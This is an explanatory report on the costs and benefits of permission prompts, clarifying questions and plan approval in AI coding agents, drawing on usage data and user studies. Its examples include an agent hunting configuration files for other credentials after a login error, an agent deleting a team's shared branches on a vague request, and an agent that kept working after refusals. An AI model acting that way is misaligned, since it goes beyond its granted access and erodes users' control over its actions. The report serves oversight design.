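# The productivity cost of check-ins, confirmations and pauses in AI agents

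## How and why AI agents stop for a person

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. A chatbot answers in text, whereas an agent can run commands on a computer, edit files, fill in web forms or send messages, and use the results to choose its next action. Software developers were the first large group to adopt agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its usage data in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface. Customer service, sales and finance each accounted for a much smaller share.

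AI agents often stop partway through a task because they need something from a person, such as permission to delete a file, a choice between two designs, or a password. The agent makes no progress on the task until the person replies, and the person usually has to interrupt something else to do so. Some of these stops prevent serious mistakes.

### What happens in one turn

An agent's model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends the user's request to the model, runs the actions the model requests, and can hold those actions back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and a set of standing instructions. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command. If it returns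 a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message.

A turn runs from the user's message to that closing message. Most turns are short, but a turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic measured a median turn of around 45 seconds in late 2025 and early 2026. By early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns ran for more than 45 minutes.

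The loop has two natural stopping points. In the middle of a turn, the harness can hold a tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. The model can also end the turn with a follow-up question instead of an answer, as Bolin notes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches", in a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent mistakes. A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, often for a single feature or fix, and developers routinely delete old ones. Branches exist both on each developer's own machine and on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Deleting a branch from the server removes it for the whole team,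 and any work that nobody has copied elsewhere may be lost.

### Four kinds of stop

An agent could have stopped in four ways before that deletion. They differ in who triggers the stop, what the person has to do, and what happens if the person doesn't respond.

| Kind of stop | Who triggers it | What the person must do | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Usually the harness, when the model requests a certain type of action | Allow or refuse one action | The action does not run |
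| Clarifying question | The model | Say what they want | The agent waits, or has to go on without the answer |
| Handover | The model or the harness, at a step the agent cannot perform | Perform the step | That part of the task stays undone |
| Plan approval | Usually the user, by choosing a planning mode in advance | Accept, change or reject a proposed course of work | The work does not start |

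With a permission prompt, the developer would see the delete command itself and decide only whether to let it run. A developer who reads the command closely will notice that it targets the server and refuse. Claude Code works this way in its Manual mode, where, according to Anthropic's documentation, the harness stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

Agents generally treat the lack of an answer as a refusal. When a script starts a Claude Code session with no person present, Claude Code denies any tool call that needs approval unless a stored rule or another program approves it. Even in modes that otherwise skip prompts, Claude Code asks before a few especially destructive deletions, such as wiping the user's home directory. The terminal then shows a two-minute countdown. If no one answers in that time, Claude Code denies the command and tells the model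 what to do instead, so that an unattended session keeps working.

The agent could ask a clarifying question earlier, before it writes a delete command. It might ask whether the developer means only the branches on their own machine or also those on the server, and how old a branch must be to count as "old". The developer then has to decide what they want, and reading a command carefully can't replace that decision. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions by real users, includes an example in which the agent paused to confirm the user's preferred workflow and offered a set of options. Claude Code has a mode for unattended use in which the harness blocks the tool for asking questions, so the model has to guess or leave the matter open.

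A handover would occur if the server rejected the agent's login. The developer's consent would not be enough, because somebody would have to sign in or supply a new access token. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, requests for missing credentials, tokens or access made up 12% of the reasons for stopping. An agent can also fail to hand over when it should. In another case from the Anthropic log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use.

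For plan approval, the developer switches on a planning mode before making the request. The agent inspects the repository and proposes a plan, such as deleting every branch that the team has already merged and nobody has touched for six months, first locally and then on the server. The developer can then decide on the whole job at once. In Claude Code, the developer can approve the plan, send it back or edit its text. When approving it, the developer also chooses how closely the harness checks the work that follows. One option lets the agent proceed largely without prompts, and another requires a separate approval for each edit. Plan approval can therefore replace many permission prompts or add one more stop to them.

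A user interruption is a separate kind of stop because neither the agent nor its harness is waiting for a decision. The developer might see the word "remote" in the output and press a key to halt the agent. If the developer had been away, the deletion would have run. *SWE-chat* gives an example in which a user asked for a change to a README file (a project's introductory notes), the agent began running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In Anthropic's study, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%).

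### Enforced prompts and chosen questions

The most important difference among stops is whether the harness enforces them or the model chooses them. In Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts but don't change what the harness allows. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes one way to build a harness-enforced control in a framework for personal agents. A developer registers a small piece of code, called a hook, to run each time an event such as "before a tool call" occurs. The hook can inspect, log, change or block the call without changing the model's reasoning.

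A hook that requires approval for deletions on the server would thus have caught the branch command however the model had interpreted the request. The model would have asked a clarifying question only if it had recognised that the request had two readings. An agent that is confident and wrong does not ask, even though this is when the user most needs a question. A rule that matches commands, by contrast, can interrupt unnecessarily. It does not detect that "old branches" is vague, so it treats that request the same as a deletion that the user spelled out by name. A model that chooses when to stop can make both mistakes. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

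Permission requests and clarifying questions can look alike on the screen. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code's software, Claude requests input in two situations, when it needs permission to use a tool and when it has a clarifying question. Both requests reach the developer's program through the same function, because Claude asks a clarifying question by calling a tool named AskUserQuestion. The harness can influence how often the model uses this tool. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

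Models also ask for permission on their own initiative. According to Bolin, the model's opening prompt in the Codex harness includes instructions on when to request permission for a command. In the Anthropic sample, 11% of the reasons for stopping were to get approval or confirmation before an action. A developer who sees "Shall I delete these branches on the server?" may assume that the software will always ask, but if the model chose to ask and no rule requires it, the next deletion may run without a question. Most of the other reasons in the sample concerned the work itself: offering the user a choice between approaches (35%), seeking diagnostic information or test results (21%), and clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%).

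### Settings that remove prompts

Users and vendors can reduce permission prompts in several ways. An allow rule is a stored setting that lets one type of action run without asking, so a developer who has allowed all commands that push changes to the server may also have allowed the agent to delete branches there. Bypass mode turns off permission prompts, with a few exceptions. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits what actions can affect, so they can run without asking. In a sandbox without network access, the agent could delete local branches but could not reach the server. A reviewer model is a separate model call that allows or blocks an action in place of the user.

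In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode, which relies on a reviewer model. Anthropic's engineers designed the reviewer to block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer approach, and the user does not have to answer anything.

### How approvals vary between products

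Permission prompts and plan approvals come in many forms. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. Wang, Li and Tian call mechanisms that pause an agent so that a person can decide "runtime approval", and found that 15 of the 21 production systems had at least one. Their six-dimension classification covers research prototypes as well as products.

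| Dimension | What it describes | Main variants |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the person approves | One command; a batch of actions; a plan; a change to a file; wider access for the agent |
| Granularity | How far one answer reaches | One command; one tool; one plan; a whole session; a reach that varies with risk |
| Trigger | When the agent pauses | Before every action; at the edge of a sandbox; above a level of estimated risk; on a match with a dangerous pattern; under the user's own rules; when the agent's confidence is low |
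| Options | What the person can answer | Yes or no; yes or no with a remembered choice; approve, edit or reject; graded levels of approval; approval with comments |
| Fatigue mitigation | How the system cuts the number of prompts | Remembered approvals; sandboxes; screening by risk; plan approval; session-wide grants; no prompts at all |
| Information | What the person sees | A bare request; the raw command; the command with an explanation of its risk; a comparison of old and new text; a plan; a summary with details on demand |

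The dimensions interact, as the branch deletion shows. If the prompt shows only the raw command, the developer sees a pattern instead of branch names, and could read it carefully and still approve deleting a colleague's unfinished work. A plan that listed the branches by name would expose the problem. But Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays accompany file changes and plans, while most prompts in production concern single commands and show little beyond the command line.

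The most common way for products to spare the user further prompts is an "always allow" option, and each use widens what the agent may do without asking. Most of the products that Wang and colleagues examined make it easy to extend an agent's permissions during a session but offer little help in narrowing them again. For example, if a developer chooses "always allow" for a harmless push, that permission may also cover a later deletion.

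### Reasons to stop

Designers broadly agree on which actions an agent should stop for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends weighing whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or outside systems, how confident the agent is in its reading of the request, how much the action costs, and whether the agent has done anything similar in the same setting. Deleting branches on the server costs little, but it is hard to reverse, affects the whole team and rests on a doubtful reading of three or four words. The guide calls for approval before any irreversible action and a question when the agent is unsure what the user meant.

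Developers express similar preferences. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. 57% also said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mostly because the agent had departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. These stated preferences do not show how many stops the developers would tolerate in a working day.

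According to Wang and colleagues, one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts if each file write, command and outside call requires approval. People who answer many prompts may stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The developer in the example needed only one stop, when the agent moved from the local machine to the server. Current products may either make that stop along with many others for harmless commands, or skip them all. The question is how much useful work is lost to all these stops, and what benefit they bring.

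## What a stop costs and where in a task it pays

A permission prompt that takes 20 seconds to answer can hold up a task for 20 seconds or for a whole night, depending on what the person is doing when it appears. The agent sits idle until the person notices the prompt, reads it and answers, and this idle time determines how much later the task finishes. The person loses only the time spent reading and answering, plus the time needed afterwards to get back into other work.

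The table applies this to one prompt in three situations. The figures are illustrative, except for the 7.5-minute delay, which is close to an average from a field study of email alerts described below.

| What the person is doing | Delay before noticing | Reading and answering | Agent idle | Resuming other work | Person's time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the agent | None | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | None | 20 seconds |
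| Working on something else | 7.5 minutes | 20 seconds | About 8 minutes | 1 minute | 80 seconds |
| Away for the night | 8 hours | 20 seconds | About 8 hours | None | 20 seconds |

A stop is a small interruption for a user who is already watching, but watching takes up their attention for the whole turn. That matters little when turns are short, as most are in Claude Code, where many users are probably still at the screen when a prompt appears.

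When the user is away, almost all of the productivity lost to a prompt comes from delay, and the amount lost depends on when the prompt appears. A prompt five minutes into an eight-hour overnight run leaves almost all the work undone by morning, while one five minutes before the end holds up only the last step. Claude Code avoids this wait in unattended sessions by denying actions that need approval, but the user may then come back to an incomplete task.

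When one person runs several agents in parallel, one agent's idle time matters less because the others keep working, but the person's attention becomes the limit. If each agent works for 10 minutes between stops and each stop takes one minute of the person's time, one person can serve at most 11 agents. If the person also needs a minute to recall what each agent was doing, the limit falls to six. A seventh agent would add no output, because at least one agent would always be waiting. In practice, agents would start to queue well before that, since their stops don't come at regular intervals.

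The calculations below measure the cost of a stop in minutes, c. This includes all of the person's time, but includes the agent's idle time only to the extent that somebody needs the result sooner. The same prompt can therefore have a c of 20 seconds for one user and several minutes for another.

### What interruptions do to other work

The hardest loss to estimate is the time a person takes to resume other work after a stop. Most of the evidence comes from research on phone calls, messages and email. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes an experiment at Cardiff University in which Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones interrupted people during a seven-step computer task. Even after a five-second interruption, people took longer than normal on the next step, because they had to work out where they were and what they had planned to do.

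An interruption can slow the next step without slowing the whole task. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager answering a backlog of email. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails, one of them without interruptions. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes. The questions were related to the job in one set and unrelated in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

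| Condition | Minutes on the emails, excluding interruptions | Average words per email | Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 22.8 | 31.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Related questions | 20.3 | 29.2 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Unrelated questions | 20.6 | 30.2 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

People finished the emails faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and they made no more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, which leads to more stress and effort. Shorter emails may account for some of the difference, especially when the questions were related to the work. Completion time did not differ significantly between related and unrelated questions. The experiment did not measure how long people took to resume after each interruption, so it can't support the popular claim that getting back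 to work takes 23 minutes.

Outside the laboratory, people can also drift away from their work. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks, 2,267 hours in all, and examined how they responded to email and instant message alerts. People switched to the message within 15 seconds for 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant message alerts. Otherwise, they took an average of about seven and a half minutes to switch for email and nearly nine for instant messages.

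After the switch, people spent an average of nine and a half minutes on email and other diversions, or eight minutes if the alert was an instant message. They then took another 11 to 17 minutes, on average, to get fully back into the work they had left. After 27% of alerts, this last phase had lasted more than two hours and people still hadn't resumed work in the window they had been using. The times varied widely. For email alerts that people answered at once, the average time to resume was 16.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of more than 27 minutes, so a few very long absences probably raised the average.

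The 16-minute figure doesn't apply to every permission prompt, because an email alert leads to an inbox full of other messages, while a permission prompt usually needs one keystroke. The study also had no comparison group without alerts, and the people interviewed afterwards said they habitually checked email anyway. The slower next step that Hodgetts and Jones found is a safer minimum estimate of the delay for someone who answers a prompt and returns directly to other work.

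The delays before answering are more likely to carry over to agents. In Iqbal and Horvitz's interviews, people who answered instant messages faster than email explained that they could reply quickly and that somebody was waiting. A permission prompt is also quick to answer, but nobody is waiting, so users may put it off for as long as they put off email. They may also have good reason to wait. Before switching to a message, people finished paragraphs at a much higher rate than usual, apparently to leave their work in a state they could return to. Letting users reach such a point before they answer a prompt makes their work easier to resume, but the agent is idle in the meantime.

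Mark and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to an agent that asks every couple of minutes. It suggests that frequent prompts could tire people without measurably slowing their other work, at least for a while. Each set of emails took only about 20 minutes, and the researchers could not tell whether people would adapt or become more stressed over a longer period. Writing code may also be harder to resume than answering short, separate emails, because a programmer has to keep more of the task in mind.

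### Horvitz's rule for asking

Software designers had to weigh the burden of a question against its benefit long before AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a general rule for doing so and applied it in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to see a calendar or make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

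The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility here means how good an outcome is for the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is:

p × (utility of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when the user does not)

The expected utilities of asking and of doing nothing have the same form. Asking usually has a middling value whether or not the user wants an appointment. It is slightly worse than making an appointment the user wants, and when the user doesn't want one, it is better than making one but worse than doing nothing. The values below are invented for illustration.

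| Option | Utility if the user wants the service | Utility if the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

At a probability of 0.5, the expected utility is 0.5 for acting, 0.55 for doing nothing and 0.75 for asking, so the program should ask. With these values, doing nothing is best below a probability of 0.25, asking is best from 0.25 to about 0.86, and acting is best above that. When the program is nearly certain either way, asking would only waste the user's time.

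The thresholds shift with the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants the action before it acts. The same reasoning applies to questions. If concentration lowers the utility of a needless question from 0.6 to 0.4, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.80. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages.

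The calculation is different for an agent than for LookOut. The user has already asked for something, so doing nothing usually means failing at the task, and the practical choice is to act or to ask. A mistaken action can also do far more harm than an unwanted calendar window. And Horvitz's framework, as LookOut used it, treats the user's answer as reliable, but a person may approve a harmful action at a permission prompt without noticing.

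### When one permission prompt pays for itself

A rule for a single prompt therefore needs four quantities: the chance p that the action is harmful, the loss L in minutes if a harmful action goes ahead, the catch rate d (the chance that the person refuses a harmful action), and the time c lost to the stop.

Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With a prompt, the person pays c every time, and harmful actions still get through at a rate of 1 − d, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The prompt is worthwhile when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

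p × d × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that the prompt prevents. The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate for any product. It assumes that one action in a hundred is harmful and that a stop takes one minute. The lower catch rate, 0.15, is close to the 13.6% that paid testers achieved in a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

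| Loss if the harmful action runs | Catch rate | Expected minutes saved | Cost of the stop | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1.00 | 1.2 | 1 | Yes, barely |
| 120 minutes | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1 | No |
| 10,000 minutes | 1.00 | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.15 | 15 | 1 | Yes |

If a mistake takes two hours to repair, the prompt saves time overall only when people read it carefully. If the repair takes 10,000 minutes, or about 21 eight-hour working days, the prompt saves time overall even when people miss most harmful actions. That is a reason to keep some prompts for severe and irreversible actions. But the protection can still be poor, since at a catch rate of 0.15 the person approves 85% of the harmful actions.

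Asking about fewer, riskier actions can make a prompt worthwhile even if the user is no more attentive. Suppose a filter selects the riskiest tenth of actions, and these include nine-tenths of the harmful ones. The chance that a selected action is harmful rises from 1% to 9%. If a harmful action wastes 120 minutes and the user catches 15% of the harmful actions they are asked about, each prompt saves 1.62 minutes on average and takes one minute. The user answers a tenth as many prompts, but the harmful actions that the filter misses run unchecked.

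The time people spend on a prompt affects both sides of the inequality. Suppose a ten-second glance catches 15% of harmful actions and a two-minute review catches 90%, again with one action in a hundred harmful. If a harmful action would lose two hours, the glance roughly breaks even and the review takes more time than it saves. If it would lose 10,000 minutes, the review saves a net 88 minutes per prompt on average and the glance only about 15. A slower prompt that makes people read is therefore worthwhile for rare, severe actions but not for routine edits. People already adjust their effort to some degree. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, found that how closely they scrutinised an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the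 action.

The inequality ignores the time lost when people refuse harmless actions and the agent has to find another way. If they refuse 1% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes ten minutes, that adds about 0.1 minutes to each stop on average and removes half of the narrow gain in the table's first row. The inequality also treats each prompt separately. If every extra prompt makes people less attentive to the rest, the true loss from each one is greater than c.

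The loss L is the hardest quantity to estimate. A team can record how long a broken build takes to repair, but the harm from a leaked password or a deleted customer database has no obvious equivalent in minutes. The rule multiplies the loss by a small probability, so a tenfold error in either one changes the result tenfold.

### How far apart to place checks

Many of an agent's mistakes, such as misreading a requirement, picking the wrong file format, or building on a faulty assumption, harm nothing outside the task, but somebody has to redo the work. For these mistakes, the useful question is how many steps the agent should take between checks.

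Suppose a person checks the work after every k steps, each check costs c minutes, each step takes t minutes, and the agent makes an error at a rate of e per step. The cost of checking, spread over the steps, is c/k. An error can occur anywhere between two checks, so on average the agent has taken about k/2 further steps by the time the person finds it. Redoing them takes about t × k/2 minutes. Since an error occurs on a fraction e of steps, the total cost per step is about:

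c/k + e × t × k/2

More frequent checks increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

k = √(2c / (e × t))

If a check takes one minute and each step takes half a minute, the best interval at an error rate of 1% is 20 steps, or ten minutes of work. At an error rate of 0.25%, it is 40 steps. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs half as many checks.

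| Steps between checks | Checking, minutes per step | Rework, minutes per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.505 |

*Costs at an error rate of 1%, with a one-minute check and half-minute steps.*

The exact interval between checks matters little near the best value. Checking twice or half as often as is optimal raises the cost by only a quarter. But checking after every step costs ten times as much as checking every 20 steps, and checking just once, after 200 steps, costs about five times as much.

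The formula assumes that errors are rare enough that two seldom occur between the same pair of checks, that the agent has to redo only the work after the error, and that the person notices every error at the next check. If people notice only half of the errors at each check, the same reasoning gives a best interval of about 12 steps instead of 20, because errors go unnoticed for longer. But this holds only if the person reviews the work afresh at each check. Someone who has already approved a faulty assumption may well approve it again, and more frequent checks could make them less careful.

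### A test of scheduled confirmation

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues developed a more detailed version of this calculation and tested it on people. They first watched eight participants use three commercial or open-source agents on tasks such as booking a hotel, filling a shopping cart and editing an image. For most tasks, participants saw the result only at the end, which seven of the eight disliked. One complained that the results were so far from the original request that the work had been a waste of time. But another said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

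Participants usually checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues call this the confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo pattern.

Their model estimates the time for each part of the pattern. Every step has its own probability of being correct, and once the agent makes an error, the model treats all later steps as wrong until somebody corrects it. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it at step j. The expected time to finish consists of:

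- the time to confirm the work at step j;
- if everything is correct, the best expected time for the rest of the task;
- if something is wrong, the time to inspect each step up to the first error, correct it and redo the work from there to step j, plus the best expected time from that point on. The model weights each possible position of the first error by its probability.

An algorithm starts at the last step, where a check always takes place, and works backwards to find the best next check from every earlier position. In one five-step example, the agent is 70% reliable on each of the first two steps, 90% on the third and 85% on each of the last two, and every check, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best plan is to check after steps 2 and 3 and then let the agent run to the end.

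Zhou and colleagues then compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants from a university community supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task. They completed one trial with each method for every kind, plus one trial without an error. Scheduled checks reduced average completion time by 13.5%, from 264.70 seconds with a final check to 228.86 seconds.

| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time to redo a step | Average time with scheduled checks | Reduction |
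|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 225 seconds | 17% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 216 seconds | 7% |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 265 seconds | 16% |

Scheduled checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, the checks made the task 4.5% slower. A check near the end can prevent little wasted work, because most of the task is done and the user will soon look at the result anyway.

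With scheduled checks, participants spent more total time on confirmation but 38% less on each confirmation, because they had to consider only the most recent steps. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on repeated work. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

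The experiment favoured checking because the agent made an error in every pair of trials that Zhou and colleagues compared, at the same point under both methods. At the accuracy rates they assumed, the agent would complete about a third of its tasks without error. Intermediate checks take time in those runs and save none, so the average saving in real use would be smaller. A bias in the other direction partly offsets this, because under the model's assumptions first errors are more likely early in a task, when checks save the most time.

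The participants also had nothing else to do. They sat in front of the agent for about 15 minutes and could answer each check as soon as it appeared. Scheduled checks saved an average of 36 seconds per task. A user who was working on something else and took seven and a half minutes to notice just one check, as people did with the email alerts they put off, would lose many times more than that. Because each stop would take much more of such a user's time, the model would place fewer checks.

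Zhou and colleagues also fixed the agent's speed and error rate, so the experiment doesn't show how well the schedule works when somebody has to estimate them. Participants compared the schedule only with a check at the end, not with checks after every step or at regular intervals. None of the errors had consequences outside the simulation. The model accounted only for completion time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include financial loss and compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

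The error rates also call for caution because Zhou and colleagues based them on trial runs of agents available in 2025, and they cite benchmarks on which agents often completed only 30% to 60% of long tasks. More reliable agents need fewer checks. In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check at almost every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, and only one, at the end, when accuracy reached 99%. With that simulation's ten-second checks and ten-second steps, the square-root formula gives a similar result at 99% accuracy, a check about every 14 steps, which is nearly the whole task.

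But reliable agents also receive longer tasks. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an 85% chance of completing 16 steps without an error but only a 13% chance of completing 200. A single check at the end suits the short task but not the long one, even though the agent's accuracy per step is the same in both.

A good schedule can space its checks unevenly. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the algorithm concentrated its checks there. When they made later checks slower, it spaced them further apart towards the end. A coding agent could similarly stop for a check after choosing a database design, because all its later work depends on that choice, and then make the routine edits without stopping.

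That principle covers only mistakes that the agent can fix by redoing work. An agent might spend three hours on a new feature and then release it to customers. If checks were scheduled only to minimise rework, one just before the release would have little value, because almost no work comes after it. But a faulty release could do far more harm than the loss of three hours' work, so the harness should ask for confirmation before the release regardless of how well the earlier steps went.

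## What users approve, reject and switch off

Claude Code users accept almost every permission prompt they see. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August, when it announced auto mode as the default. The apparent drop in rejections, from 7% to 3%, doesn't establish a trend, because Anthropic didn't say which users, sessions or dates either figure covers. The mix of prompts probably changed too, because more users wrote rules to skip some of them and others moved to auto mode.

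Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate itself supports only the claim that users approve nearly everything. A blunter version of the argument also claims that users don't read the prompts, that unread prompts stop nothing, and that removing them would therefore lose nothing. Those claims need other evidence.

### What an approval rate can show

Most prompts deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, a user who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake approves 99.9% of them.

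The approval rate depends on three quantities: the chance p that an action is harmful, the catch rate d, and the share f of harmless actions that the user refuses. It equals:

1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

The table applies this to four imaginary users, with one harmful action in 1,000.

| User | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
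| Refuses all harmful actions and nothing else | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Refuses all harmful actions and some unwanted but harmless ones | 100% | 3% | 96.9% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 3% | 3% | 97.0% |

The last two users have almost the same approval rate, although one catches every harmful action and the other misses nearly all of them. The 97% rate that Anthropic reported is consistent with either kind of user, or with a mixture of attentive users and users who approve everything.

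Users rejected 3% of prompts, or 30 in every 1,000, and at this base rate no more than one of those 30 could have been harmful. They must have rejected the others for different reasons, perhaps because the agent had misread the task or chosen a clumsy method. Few people reject prompts at random, so somebody was reading at least some of them.

The share of harmful actions is uncertain but almost certainly small. Anthropic says that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, Anthropic judged 0.8% to be irreversible, and an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer, is often what the user wanted. Anthropic assembled only 52 real examples of Claude overreaching to test its reviewer model, though each had to be something dangerous that Claude attempted in a real session and that someone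 recorded.

An experiment can measure attention better because the researcher knows which actions users should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of those that went beyond the tasks.

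If only one action in 100 had been overreach, and people had judged overreach and other actions as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 93.6% of all actions. That is very close to the figure Anthropic published in March, yet people in the experiment stopped 60% of the overreach. People can therefore approve most actions and still exercise useful judgement.

The participants also allowed some kinds of overreach more often than others. Of the people asked about every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed a public post saying the user was travelling. About a third allowed the assistant to read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

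Yan's participants had an easier job than a developer, though. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so people had frequent reminders to stay alert. Paid testers in Anthropic's coding study, who each saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones, caught a much smaller share.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

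Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its permission prompts, and presents the contrast as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible, because a plan is written in ordinary language and the user has usually asked to see it. A request to run a shell command may arrive while the user is doing something else, and the command may be hard to understand even if they read it.

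But the two percentages aren't directly comparable as measures of attention, because one plan contains many choices. If a plan consists of 16 independent choices and a user objects to each with a probability of 3%, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. Users could therefore reject plans at the observed rate while being no more critical of each choice than of each command. This is only a possible explanation, because real choices are not independent and Anthropic doesn't say how many a typical plan contains.

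Rejecting a plan also means something different from refusing a command. A user can send a plan back because it omits a test or uses the wrong library, even if nothing in it is dangerous. Planning is meant to bring out such disagreements early, when they take little work to settle. Refusing a command leaves the user with more to sort out, because the agent may try another route. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals.

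The low rejection rate on commands can't be explained by Claude Code users accepting whatever the agent shows them, given the plan figure. They often object when they can judge what they are shown and have a useful way to respond. Replacing command prompts with plans would not necessarily catch more harmful actions, though, because a sound plan can still lead to a bad command.

### What practitioners say they read and refuse

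Practitioners' own accounts give better reason to doubt that they read every prompt. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups overlap.

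The same people drew firm distinctions between kinds of request.

| Request or circumstance | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| An isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited access | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| An action that does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
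| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator rights over the machine | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

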